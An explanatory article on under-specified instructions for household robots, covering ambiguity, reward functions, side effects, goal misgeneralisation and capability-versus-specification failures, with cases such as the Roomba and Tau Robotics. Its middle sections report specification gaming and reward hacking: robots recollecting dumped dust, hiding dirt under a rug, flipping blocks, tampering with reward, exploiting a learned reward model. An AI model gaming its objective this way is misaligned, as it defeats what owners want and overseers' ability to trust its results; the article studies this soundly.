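# Under-specified tasks for household robots: what an instruction to vacuum leaves open

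## What does an instruction to vacuum leave open?

Household robots do physical chores in people's homes. The most familiar is the robot vacuum, but research laboratories also work with robots whose arms can carry a cup or wipe a table. All of them need some description of the job, and people give short ones. A task description is under-specified when several different behaviours satisfy it but the person wants only some of them. Roboticists and linguists work on under-specification, as do researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

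"Vacuum the living room" sounds complete. Yet a robot that starts at three in the morning has followed it, and so has one that works at full power beside a sleeping baby. Nine questions stay open, and eight of them have a yes-or-no form:

| Open question | Yes-or-no form | Kind of gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which area? | Does the floor under the sofa count? | Unclear reference |
| How clean? | Is one pass enough? | Missing degree |
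| When? | May the robot start now? | Missing time |
| How loud? | May it use full suction? | Missing degree |
| What may it move? | May it push the chairs aside? | Unstated constraint |
| What must it not suck up? | Should it steer around small toys? | Unstated constraint |
| Whom must it not disturb? | May it run while someone naps in the room? | Unstated constraint |
| When should it stop? | If the battery runs out, should it recharge and finish? | Missing degree |
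| What if two wishes conflict? | (none) | Unstated priority |

An unclear reference does not identify exactly which place or object the owner means. In an open-plan flat, for example, the living room may run into the kitchen with no wall between them. When a degree or a time is missing, the owner has one in mind but has not stated it. Constraints rule out certain ways of reaching the goal. Priorities determine which of the owner's wishes matter most when the robot cannot satisfy them all.

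Gaps can also be sorted by who could fill them, as in AmbiK, a set of ambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes AmbiK's categories as human preferences, common-sense knowledge and safety. Gaps of the same type can differ in who could fill them. A stranger could supply the unstated constraint that a vacuum should steer around a toy brick, but the constraint that it should leave the chairs alone may be particular to one household. For instance, some blind people arrange their belongings carefully so that they can find them, and *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) points out that a robot that moves things unexpectedly can disrupt that order. The same paper also treats how clean someone wants their home as an individual matter, and warns against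 predicting it from the person's demographic group.

### What owners have in mind

For *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) visited 11 people aged 67 to 94 at home and asked what they would want from a robot assistant. Several of their answers were about things that people are unlikely to include in a command.

One woman of 74 already owned a robot vacuum. She did not want a robot to choose when to run, because she had to clear objects out of its way to keep it from getting stuck. She added, "I don't want it running when the kids are here," because they stand in its way and it bumps into them. But she guessed it would be all right for the robot to run if it sensed a lot of dirt that the kids had tracked in. It is unclear whether this exception applies while the kids are still in the room, which is a real example of the ninth question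 in the table.

Another woman, also 74, would let a robot work only when she told it to. She wanted to do the chores with it and could not predict when she would be free, since five minutes later she might be asleep in her chair. A man of 75 hoped that a robot would keep his rug cleaner between visits from his regular house cleaner. He seems to need less than a thorough clean from the robot, because a person with better equipment is coming anyway.

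These wishes are specific, and two owners could easily use the same words for incompatible jobs. The study can't show how common any of the wishes is, because it had only eleven participants, recruited through flyers, calls to earlier participants and word of mouth.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, uncertainty and missing detail

Researchers have used several terms for these gaps inconsistently. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies for treating the terms as interchangeable and propose a separate meaning for each.

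- Ambiguity arises when an expression maps to two or more distinct interpretations. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when several apples lie there.
- Vagueness belongs to concepts with indeterminate boundaries. In "Clean this table thoroughly", no line separates thorough from not quite thorough.
- Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge. A robot told to fetch a toy car from under the table may be unable to see, from where it stands, whether the car is there.

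One command can have all of these problems at once, as "Bring me the small box from the other room later" does. Distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ. The robot that cannot see the toy car should move and look. Looking won't tell it what "thoroughly" means to the person who said it, so it needs evidence about that person or an answer to a question. Sun and colleagues also divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from knowledge or abilities that the robot lacks, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in a changing environment, such as where people will walk next.

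In a house with one living room, the instruction "vacuum the living room" has one meaning, and its verb is no vaguer than most. But it leaves out when to vacuum, even if the robot has a perfect map. Philosophers of language have a separate category for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who announces that he will visit one of them. His meaning is clear, but he hasn't said which sister. The entry calls this generality or under-specification and distinguishes it from ambiguity, which requires more than one meaning.

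By that standard, the several apples are a doubtful case of ambiguity, since "apple" means the same thing whichever one the speaker wants. Sun and colleagues could probably count the missing hour as vagueness, because the dictionary definitions they start from include a lack of sufficient detail. Whatever the label, software that checks a command only for double meanings and fuzzy words will treat "vacuum the living room" as clear.

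### Why speakers leave so much out

The encyclopedia entry's second example is a diner who orders filet mignon. The order does not specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw, so the speaker relies on the setting to make that clear. A diner in a restaurant would be annoyed to get the raw meat that any customer at a butcher's counter would expect.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this reliance in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that conversation is normally a cooperative effort, in which participants expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at each stage. Under quantity, he listed two maxims: be as informative as required, and no more informative than that. He meant these principles to apply beyond talk. Someone helping to mend a car should hand over four screws when the job needs four, not two or six. Someone helping with a cake should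 not offer an oven cloth while the other person is still mixing, even though it might be useful later.

Both maxims apply to an instruction to vacuum. An owner who says only "vacuum the living room" gives as much information as a cooperative helper would need, and expects the helper to work out the rest. Grice thought the rule against saying too much was open to dispute, since extra words might merely waste time. But he also saw that they can mislead, because the hearer may suppose there is some particular point in them. A human cleaner told to "vacuum the living room, and don't knock over the lamp" will wonder what is wrong with the lamp. A full specification would often communicate something false to a person, so people have a reason besides laziness to keep the command short.

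A robot may have to infer such a constraint from a remark that doesn't mention one. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) for robot arms, includes a task of putting a white mug on a plate. In one version, the prompt adds that the mug has just come out of the microwave and its body is too hot to touch, so the robot should infer that it must grasp the handle. In another task, the robot has to put alphabet soup and a box of cream cheese in a basket, and the prompt includes "Guests will use them immediately" instead of "speed up".

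Grice offered what he called a dull explanation of why people follow the conversational maxims: they learned to in childhood and have kept the habit. A robot vacuum never learned this habit, but its owner still speaks to it as if to a cooperative helper. The details that such a helper would fill in must therefore come from another source.

### Features, rewards and policies

To make a robot respect a wish, engineers must first express the wish in terms of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as dust left, noise or broken objects. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, described simulated living-room scenes with 29 features, including the number of children present, the distance to the nearest animal and whether music is playing. They asked 15 people per scene to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be for a robot to vacuum, carry food or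 start a conversation there. Vacuuming very close to people got low ratings.

Their list has no entry for the time of day or for whether anyone is asleep. A robot with only those 29 numbers could not represent the wish of the woman who might be dozing in her chair. The ratings also came from strangers looking at pictures rather than from owners. *GRACE* (2024) uses a later extension of the data with three robot models and 9,238 annotators, and *StARS* (2026) uses the extended set to model appropriateness person by person.

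A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible in total. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Take a vacuum with the reward

reward = −(dust left) − w × (noise),

where *w* is the weight on noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full power leaves 5 units of dust and makes 70 units of noise, while the quiet setting leaves 10 and makes 55. If *w* is 0, full power scores −5 against −10 and wins. If *w* is 0.5, full power scores −40, the quiet setting scores −37.5, and quiet wins. The choice flips at *w* = 1/3. Nothing in "vacuum the living room" fixes *w*.

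*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports how an unspecified weight can affect a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The features were closeness to a cat, closeness to a stove and the direction of the knife. The experimenters left one under-specified at a time and let each method ask ten queries to learn the rest. With the cat left open, the standard method's best-ranked paths still took the knife substantially closer to the cat, and with the stove left open, they passed nearer the stove. But with the knife's direction left open, the standard method did about as well as the paper's improved one, so a gap in the description does not always affect the robot's behaviour. The comparison is based on watching the top few paths and is best taken as an illustration.

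The third term is policy, the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *ADAPT* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot may find the microwave already occupied although no instruction mentioned it, writes the policy as π: (*o*ₜ, *l*) ↦ *a*ₜ. The policy takes what the robot observes at time *t* and the instruction *l*, and returns an action *a*ₜ. A vacuum must run at some noise level and start at some hour, so each question the instruction leaves open gets an answer, whether or not anybody chose it.

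An instruction to vacuum also leaves open which values should come first, and the robot's model fills that gap with its own priorities. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 synthetic household scenes in which several plausible actions serve different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches, crying, and the robot can mop the floor or try to comfort her. When not told which value to put first, ten vision-language models (systems that take in both images and text) tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom chose the action that protected privacy. Language models wrote most of the scenes and value labels, so the exact ranking is less certain than the finding that the models had a ranking without being given one.

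### Counting the tasks behind one sentence

Eight questions with two possible answers each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Each combination is a different task, and the same four-word instruction fits all of them. Each answer the robot gets halves the number of possible tasks, leaving 128 after one answer, 64 after two, and one after eight.

Owners do not care about every question. Someone who is indifferent to three of the eight would accept 2³ = 8 of the 256 tasks, or one in 32. If a robot guesses each question correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right with a probability of only 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

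The count is only illustrative. Most of the real questions have more than two answers, and eight questions with three answers each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 tasks. However, some answers depend on others. In an empty house, for example, it hardly matters how loud the machine is or whom it might disturb. The instruction also leaves priorities open, and there are six ways to rank a clean floor, quiet and speed alone.

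### How research avoided the problem

For years, the standard tests of household robots barely covered any of this. Min, Puig and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Situated Instruction Following* that the tests usually put a robot alone in an empty house and gave it artificially "complete" instructions. Their example of ordinary speech is a request for a cup. If the person asking is pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, they probably want the dirty cup in the living room; if they are at the bathroom sink, they want a clean one.

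One study put a simulated person in the house and compared three kinds of errand. In the simplest, the object and its destination stayed where they were. In the second, the person had moved the object and given a hint about where it was. In the hardest, the robot had to bring the object to a person who was walking away. Scores went up to 100 and rewarded both success and a short route. With perfect perception, in houses it had not seen before, a planner built on the language model GPT-4o scored 81 on the simplest errands, 52 when the object had moved and 38 when the person was moving.

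A robot can also treat a clear instruction as if it left something open. On the errands with a moving person, the planner succeeded 75% of the time when the destination was ambiguous but only 15% when it was clear. On the clear errands, it kept following the person to gather evidence it did not need, and the scoring counted prolonged following as failure.

Researchers have since given newer models the harder kind of test. *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 400 household tasks in which the robot gets a full description of the house and a natural request, but not the goals or constraints. In one task, a grandmother mentions that rain is blowing into the office and that her grandson is about to call, and asks for her cup and the small table. The robot should work out that the window needs closing and the cup needs washing. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, achieved the hidden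 goals in 45.5% of such tasks in one simulator and 46.2% in another. It scored 73.5% and 64.6% when a staged procedure had it pick out the relevant objects and write down the goals before acting. Some of that gain comes from built-in household rules and a fixed program that carries out the steps, rather than from a better reading of the request.

Each of these tasks has a hidden answer that nearly any sensible helper would reach. Li and colleagues leave household preferences to future work, so a robot could score 100% on their test and still be unable to tell whether this grandmother minds the vacuum running during the call.

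## How does a literal reading of the task lead to unwanted behaviour?

A robot that works from a reward function chooses whatever actions bring the highest total reward, so mistakes in the function lead to unwanted behaviour. Designers can reward something that often accompanies a clean room but isn't the same thing, such as the weight of dust in the bin, or leave out something the owner cares about, such as not breaking a lamp.

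### Scoring the wrong thing

A clever robot vacuum scored on how much dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift could earn a high score by carrying dirt into the room every morning and then removing it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), suggests this seemingly reasonable measure and then warns about the problem in a footnote.

Suppose a room holds 10 g of dust and the robot earns one point for each gram measured by a scale under its bin. If it vacuums the room once, it scores 10. If it then empties the bin onto the carpet and vacuums up the same dust, and does this nine times, it scores 100.

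Russell and Norvig answered that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is. Suppose the robot now earns one point for each minute the floor is clean during an hour. Collecting the dust takes five minutes and dumping it takes no time.

| Behaviour | Points for grams collected | Points for minutes of clean floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum once, then stop | 10 | 55 |
| Vacuum and dump, ten collections in all | 100 | 10 |

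The new score reverses the ranking, but it still omits most of what the owner wants. A robot that works at three in the morning gets the same 55 points. One that finishes a minute sooner by using full power or shoving the chairs aside gets 56. The robot could also raise its score by blocking the doorway, which would stop people treading crumbs into the carpet. Russell and Norvig suggested counting electricity and noise as well. They also pointed out that the timing of the measurement matters, because a score for the first hour alone would favour a machine that starts fast and does little afterwards.

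A score for clean floors also needs a way to detect dirt, which is harder than weighing what the robot has collected. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaner with a simple sensor. The cleaner moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and can either carry the dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt scores as much as removing it. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that carried it to the bin averaged 23.9.

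Osei then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. The trained cleaner scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor without taking any dirt to the bin. Osei had built the loophole in and trained on a single layout, so the result shows only that an ordinary learning program will use an easy loophole when there is one. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, because a final score of 23 means that three dirty squares had stopped registering as dirty, but the paper's separate tally for this cleaner has only two.

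*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better task description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Someone asking a person to stack two blocks would not think to mention either condition.

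A hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum, rewarding it for speed and penalising it whenever its bumper sensors hit something. It learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumpers on the back. The story is plausible but anecdotal. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, gives only the owner's tweet as an original source. The same list includes a similar case from a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew, in which a Lego robot earned reward for staying on a track. The robot could turn left, turn right or go forward. It learned to creep backwards along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid the curve ahead.

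### Leaving something out

A feature missing from a reward function has, in effect, a weight of zero. Suppose a robot earns one point per gram of dust, and a floor lamp stands in front of the last 0.1 g. The robot gains 0.1 points by knocking the lamp over and loses nothing for breaking it, even if the lamp is an heirloom. It behaves as if the designer had decided that lamps were worthless, even if the designer only forgot about them.

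*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to explore side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that the task did not require and the objective did not mention. A designer who worries about a vase in the robot's path can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such hazard. If the objective covers only one aspect of a room, the robot may severely disrupt the rest for even a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues expected such disruption to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people prefer.

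"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses reward hacking, which overlaps heavily with specification gaming, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot can only check that the office is clean through its own imperfect sensors, so its designer might reward it for seeing no messes. It could then earn the reward by closing its eyes. If the designer instead rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it could make more messes to clean, like the vacuum in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

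Another designer might notice that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Bleach use tracked cleaning only while the robot wasn't rewarded for it. Once a robot has found an easy source of reward like this, its reward function gives it no reason to go back to mopping.

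"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes safe exploration, a problem that can arise even when the reward function is correct. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and common learning methods choose some of these actions at random. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. A penalty for electrical damage would teach it this only after the damage had happened. A bad experiment in a video game loses some points, while one in a building may destroy the robot or someone's property. Programmers can forbid specific dangerous actions in advance, which works when the dangers are few and familiar. An instruction to vacuum the living room leaves open what the robot may try there while it is still learning.

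### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Breaking one lamp for the sake of 0.1 g of dust is a single bad choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a robot with an incomplete reward keeps on improving its score. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The owner cares about several features and always prefers more of each.
- The features compete for limited resources. Once those run out, raising one feature means lowering another.
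- The robot's reward covers only some of the features, and rises with each one it covers.
- Every feature has a lowest possible value.
- The robot continues until its reward is as high as it can go, and nobody stops it or changes the reward.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every feature missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the reward omits quiet, and the robot has finished while the room is still a little quieter than it has to be. The robot could then give up some of that quiet, use the freed resources for cleaning, and raise its reward, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

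A small case, adapted from an example of theirs about recommending online content, shows the effect on the owner. Let *c* be how clean the floor is, *q* how quiet the room is and *o* how well the objects in it have survived. The owner's total is *c* + *q* + *o*. None of the three can fall below zero, and limited time and battery power impose the constraint

*c*² + *q*² + *o*² ≤ 81.

Low suction and careful steering both use up time that could go into removing dust. The robot's reward is *c* alone. One path it could take is:

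| Clean floor (the robot's reward) | Quiet | Intact objects | Owner's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Every row uses the whole budget. The owner benefits at first, because the cleanliness score rises by three points while the intact-objects score drops by only one. Later, raising cleanliness from 7 to 8 lowers the intact-objects score by three. The robot ends with a spotless floor in a loud room full of broken things, and the owner is worse off than before it started. Someone who inspected only the floor would have seen steady improvement.

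In this case the owner's loss stops at 4 points, because nothing can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases. For any total *u*, however low, the robot will eventually push the owner down to *u* or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. This guarantee holds for every incomplete reward if and only if, for each *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* to the owner form a compact set, which here means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.

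The same relentless optimisation doesn't always leave the owner worse off. If the robot were too light to break much and had a weak motor, so that intact objects couldn't fall below 7 or quiet below 4, it would stop at a clean-floor value of 4. The owner's total would then be 15, which is better than the starting point. A loss is also not guaranteed if each added point of clean floor always reduces quiet by one point. If the owner values the two equally, the total stays the same.

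Some household wishes don't fit the model. Nobody wants a room to be as warm as possible, or a chair to be as far left as possible. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the decline takes, so it is open to a practical objection.

### Do real robots optimise hard enough?

A sceptic can accept the theorem and still doubt that any household robot would get past the first rows of the table. Amodei and colleagues conceded something similar in 2016, writing that the relatively simple systems of the time might not have these problems, or that developers could correct them during testing without much harm. Krakovna and colleagues' reasoning also gives the objection some support. A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer one may miss it and stay closer to what the designer meant. On this view, a mediocre learner is safer, but upgrading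 it could remove that safety.

Some failures take very little search to find. A vacuum that gives no weight to noise will choose full power after comparing just two settings. Smingleigh's Roomba, which was penalised for hitting its bumper sensors, only had to learn to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot-arm policies to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of an attempt against the instruction. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. Training with this reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points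 and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training.

| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score as reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion as reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

None of these policies was a powerful optimiser. The policy that had learned to open the wrong drawer opened the right one in fewer than one in five attempts.

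Luo and colleagues explain why so little optimisation was enough. When training has only just begun to favour high scores, the frequency of an outcome changes at a proportional rate of

(average reward for that outcome) − (average reward over all attempts).

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Successes and wrong-drawer failures scored 0.32 and 0.29 above the overall average, so training makes both more common at nearly the same rate. The other failures, which average about 0.18 by subtraction, become rarer. The slightly higher score for successes did not help, because both outcomes were replacing attempts that scored much worse. Gentler training slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures but did not stop it. The sceptic's objection therefore fails for this kind of error, because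 the damage begins with the first step of training.

The same reward model was harmless in some other settings. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. In one arrangement, training on Robometer's score raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In two others, it fell from 18% to zero. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted all three results from the starting policy's scores, so the outcome depends on details that designers can check before training.

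The experiment on the physical arm was small, with three trained policies per reward. The two rewards' wrong-drawer rates differed by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Other measured cases from 2025 and 2026 are few, and they are weaker evidence about robots in homes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's judgement of its attempts. The reward the model gave rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a simulation that deliberately includes a region where a robot can tamper with its own reward. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to tamper when a goal lay inside that region, but rarely discovered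 tampering by chance. *ConRFT* (2025), which covers training on real robot arms, mentions only a risk that the arm might settle in a position that makes an automatic success detector wrongly report success.

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a milder case. A reward that leads four-legged robots to trot made a six-legged one bounce with all its feet leaving the ground together, so the researchers had to add reward terms describing the gait they wanted. Most such cases may end with a similar fix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", and engineers who fix an odd behaviour in an afternoon have little reason to publish it. Published cases would then understate how common the problem is, but developers would also be catching many of these failures before robots reach people's homes.

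## Did the robot fail because it could not do the task or because the task was badly specified?

A robot vacuum may leave dust under a sofa because it can't fit its vacuum head there or can't see that the floor continues. This is a capability failure, meaning the robot lacks the perception, planning or motor skill to do what the owner wanted, even with a complete description of the job. Or the robot may be able to clean there, but neither the command nor its reward function included that patch of floor. This is a specification failure, meaning the robot competently pursued a goal that differed from the owner's because someone had stated the goal wrongly or incompletely.

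Before trying to fix anything, an engineer needs to know whether the robot couldn't do the task or the task was badly specified. If a robot leaves the floor under a sofa dirty, a slimmer vacuum head will help only if the robot couldn't fit there. If it could fit but wasn't told to clean there, it needs a clearer command.

### Giving the robot the complete description

One test is to give the robot a complete description of the task, change nothing else, and see whether it still fails. If the robot follows spoken or written commands, the engineer adds the missing sentence. If it learned from a reward function, the engineer corrects the function and retrains the robot with the same hardware, learning program and amount of practice.

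The added description should cover the result and its limits but not the method. "Include the floor under the sofa" is fair. "Lower the handle, push forward for half a metre, then sweep left" gives the robot a plan it might have been unable to make itself, so a success would seem to show that the original description was bad when the robot really lacked planning skill. Conversely, a robot that has trouble following long instructions may fail when given a two-page description, and so seem unable to do a job well within its abilities.

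An incomplete command will often explain only some of the failures. Suppose a robot leaves dust under the sofa in 40 of 100 runs when the command doesn't mention the sofa, and in 10 of 100 when it does. The incomplete command then accounts for about 30 of the 40 failures, and the other 10 need another explanation.

### When the feedback was right and the goal still came out wrong

A learning robot can also fail in a third way, which the test would misclassify. In goal misgeneralisation, the designers give correct feedback throughout training, but the robot learns an unintended goal that happened to earn the same reward as the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that several policies may score well in training, and which one the learning program finds depends on chance and on the program's built-in biases. Two policies with identical training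 scores can behave differently in a new situation.

A robot vacuum might train in homes where people always close the curtains before a nap. Its reward function correctly penalises noise while someone is asleep. The vacuum could learn to be quiet when someone is asleep or when the curtains are closed, and it would earn the same reward either way. If it learned the curtain rule, it will run at full power past someone sleeping with the curtains open.

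Shah and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, gaining reward for entering the correct next sphere and losing reward for entering a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot as well and kept losing reward. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and start exploring.

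The agent still steered around obstacles skilfully, so this was not a capability failure. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Getting stuck also hurt the score less. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that capably followed the anti-expert scored well below zero. The agent came from earlier research and nobody had built it to show this flaw, but the researchers had to invent the anti-expert to expose it.

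By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. That suggests a second step for the diagnostic test.

| Kind of failure | After correcting the description | After a little extra training in the new situation |
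| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification failure | Goes away | (not needed) |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Remains | Goes away |
| Capability failure | Remains | Remains |

The last column is a matter of degree, because enough training can fix many capability failures too. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they don't specify how much tuning counts as a little.

Goal misgeneralisation also needs a different fix from a badly specified task. In another of their simulations, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained only on short games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same reward function on games four times as long behaved correctly, because they had already experienced worlds without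 monsters. By analogy, the curtain-watching vacuum needs to train in some homes where people sleep in daylight.

### The Roomba and the dog

In August 2016 Jesse Newton, a Roomba owner in Arkansas, described on Facebook how his robot vacuum had started its nightly run after his puppy made a mess on the floor. The robot drove through the mess and spread it around the house. The post spread worldwide, and iRobot, which makes the Roomba, told *The Guardian* that it often saw this happen. The company advised against scheduling the vacuum in a home where a dog might have an accident.

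By this test, the incident was a capability failure, because a complete description would not have prevented it. Roombas of that time could not tell dog mess from any other patch of floor, so the robot would have driven the same route even if Newton had been able to add "and avoid anything the dog leaves behind".

That verdict is correct but incomplete, because the robot's task didn't exclude dog mess either. Even if the Roomba could have detected the mess perfectly, nothing in its task would have made it avoid the mess. The capability failure hid this specification failure, which shows up only when the test is also run in the other direction, by giving the robot the missing skill and leaving the task description unchanged.

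| | The task leaves out dog mess | The task includes a rule to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot cannot recognise it | Spreads it | Spreads it |
| The robot can recognise it | Spreads it | Steers around it |

Only the bottom right-hand cell gives the owner a clean floor, so iRobot had to change both what the robot could detect and what it was told to avoid. The Roomba j7+, released in September 2021, has a front camera, software trained on pictures to recognise obstacles such as cords and solid pet waste, and a rule to keep away from them. The company promised to replace a machine that failed to avoid solid pet waste in its first year. An engineer who had run only the original test might have built only the detector, found that the robot still drove through the mess, and wrongly concluded that the detector was bad.

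### Cleaning by remote control

CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a 2026 cleaning service from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company whose human-shaped robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. The service is a pilot programme open to 1,000 households. People steer the robots remotely and can fill many of the gaps in an instruction. A human operator already knows that a customer who asks for a clean bathroom does not want the soap dish broken, so when the work still goes wrong, a lack of common sense is a less likely explanation.

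Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises what happened when a reporter for MIT Technology Review booked the service. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said heat had shut down the pilot's control equipment. The second visit went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

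The stalls were plainly capability failures, because the equipment overheated and no description of the job would have prevented that. The taps and the fallen objects probably were too. A pilot knows that taps should be off, but may not be able to see a drip through the robot's cameras or feel through a 3D-printed claw whether the handle has turned far enough. The pilot could also have been careless, and the news summary is too short to rule that out.

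A pilot still doesn't know the customer's particular wishes. Suppose a customer says to leave an old chest of drawers alone, but the pilot doesn't hear it and the robot starts wiping the chest. Repeating the instruction would fix the problem, so by the test this is a specification failure, even though the customer's instruction was complete. The company has to repair the microphone or make sure the pilot confirms what the customer said.

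The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in the work that Tau's robots do without a pilot. Weinzierl said that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America. But Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* reports that the company's chief executive, Alexander Koch, had told CBS News that the robots did not know where to vacuum without direction, which came mostly from people. These statements could both be true, since a robot may be able to push a vacuum over a floor and still need someone to tell it which floor to clean.

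Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek article based on a Reuters report, adds that early in its training the robot sometimes missed spots behind or under tables and chairs. It learns many of its tasks by imitating people's movements. A recording of someone vacuuming behind a chair shows both that the floor there is part of the task and how to reach it. If the robot improves after a thousand more recordings, nobody can tell from the improvement alone whether it had not known to clean there or had not known how. An engineer can't easily specify the task more fully for a robot that learns this way without also changing its skill.

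### Telling a model what the person prefers

Researchers can separate these two causes of failure in simulation. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a benchmark of 290 household preferences called Preference-based Planning. Of these, 75 concern how to carry out an action, such as whether to fill a cup halfway or completely. Another 135 concern choices such as whether food belongs in the fridge or on the counter, and 80 concern the order of tasks.

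Each test gives a model three unlabelled recordings of a simulated person's earlier behaviour, then a short instruction in a new scene. "Prepare an apple", for example, leaves open whether to wash or cut the apple and where to put it. The recordings contain several habits, so the model must work out which of them matters for the instruction. Some models watched video, while others received a written log of every action and object, so they did not have to interpret images.

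The researchers varied how the preference reached the model:

- In the end-to-end condition, the model went straight from the recordings to a plan, and the prompt did not mention preferences.
- In the two-stage condition, the model first put into words what it thought the person preferred, and then planned on that basis.
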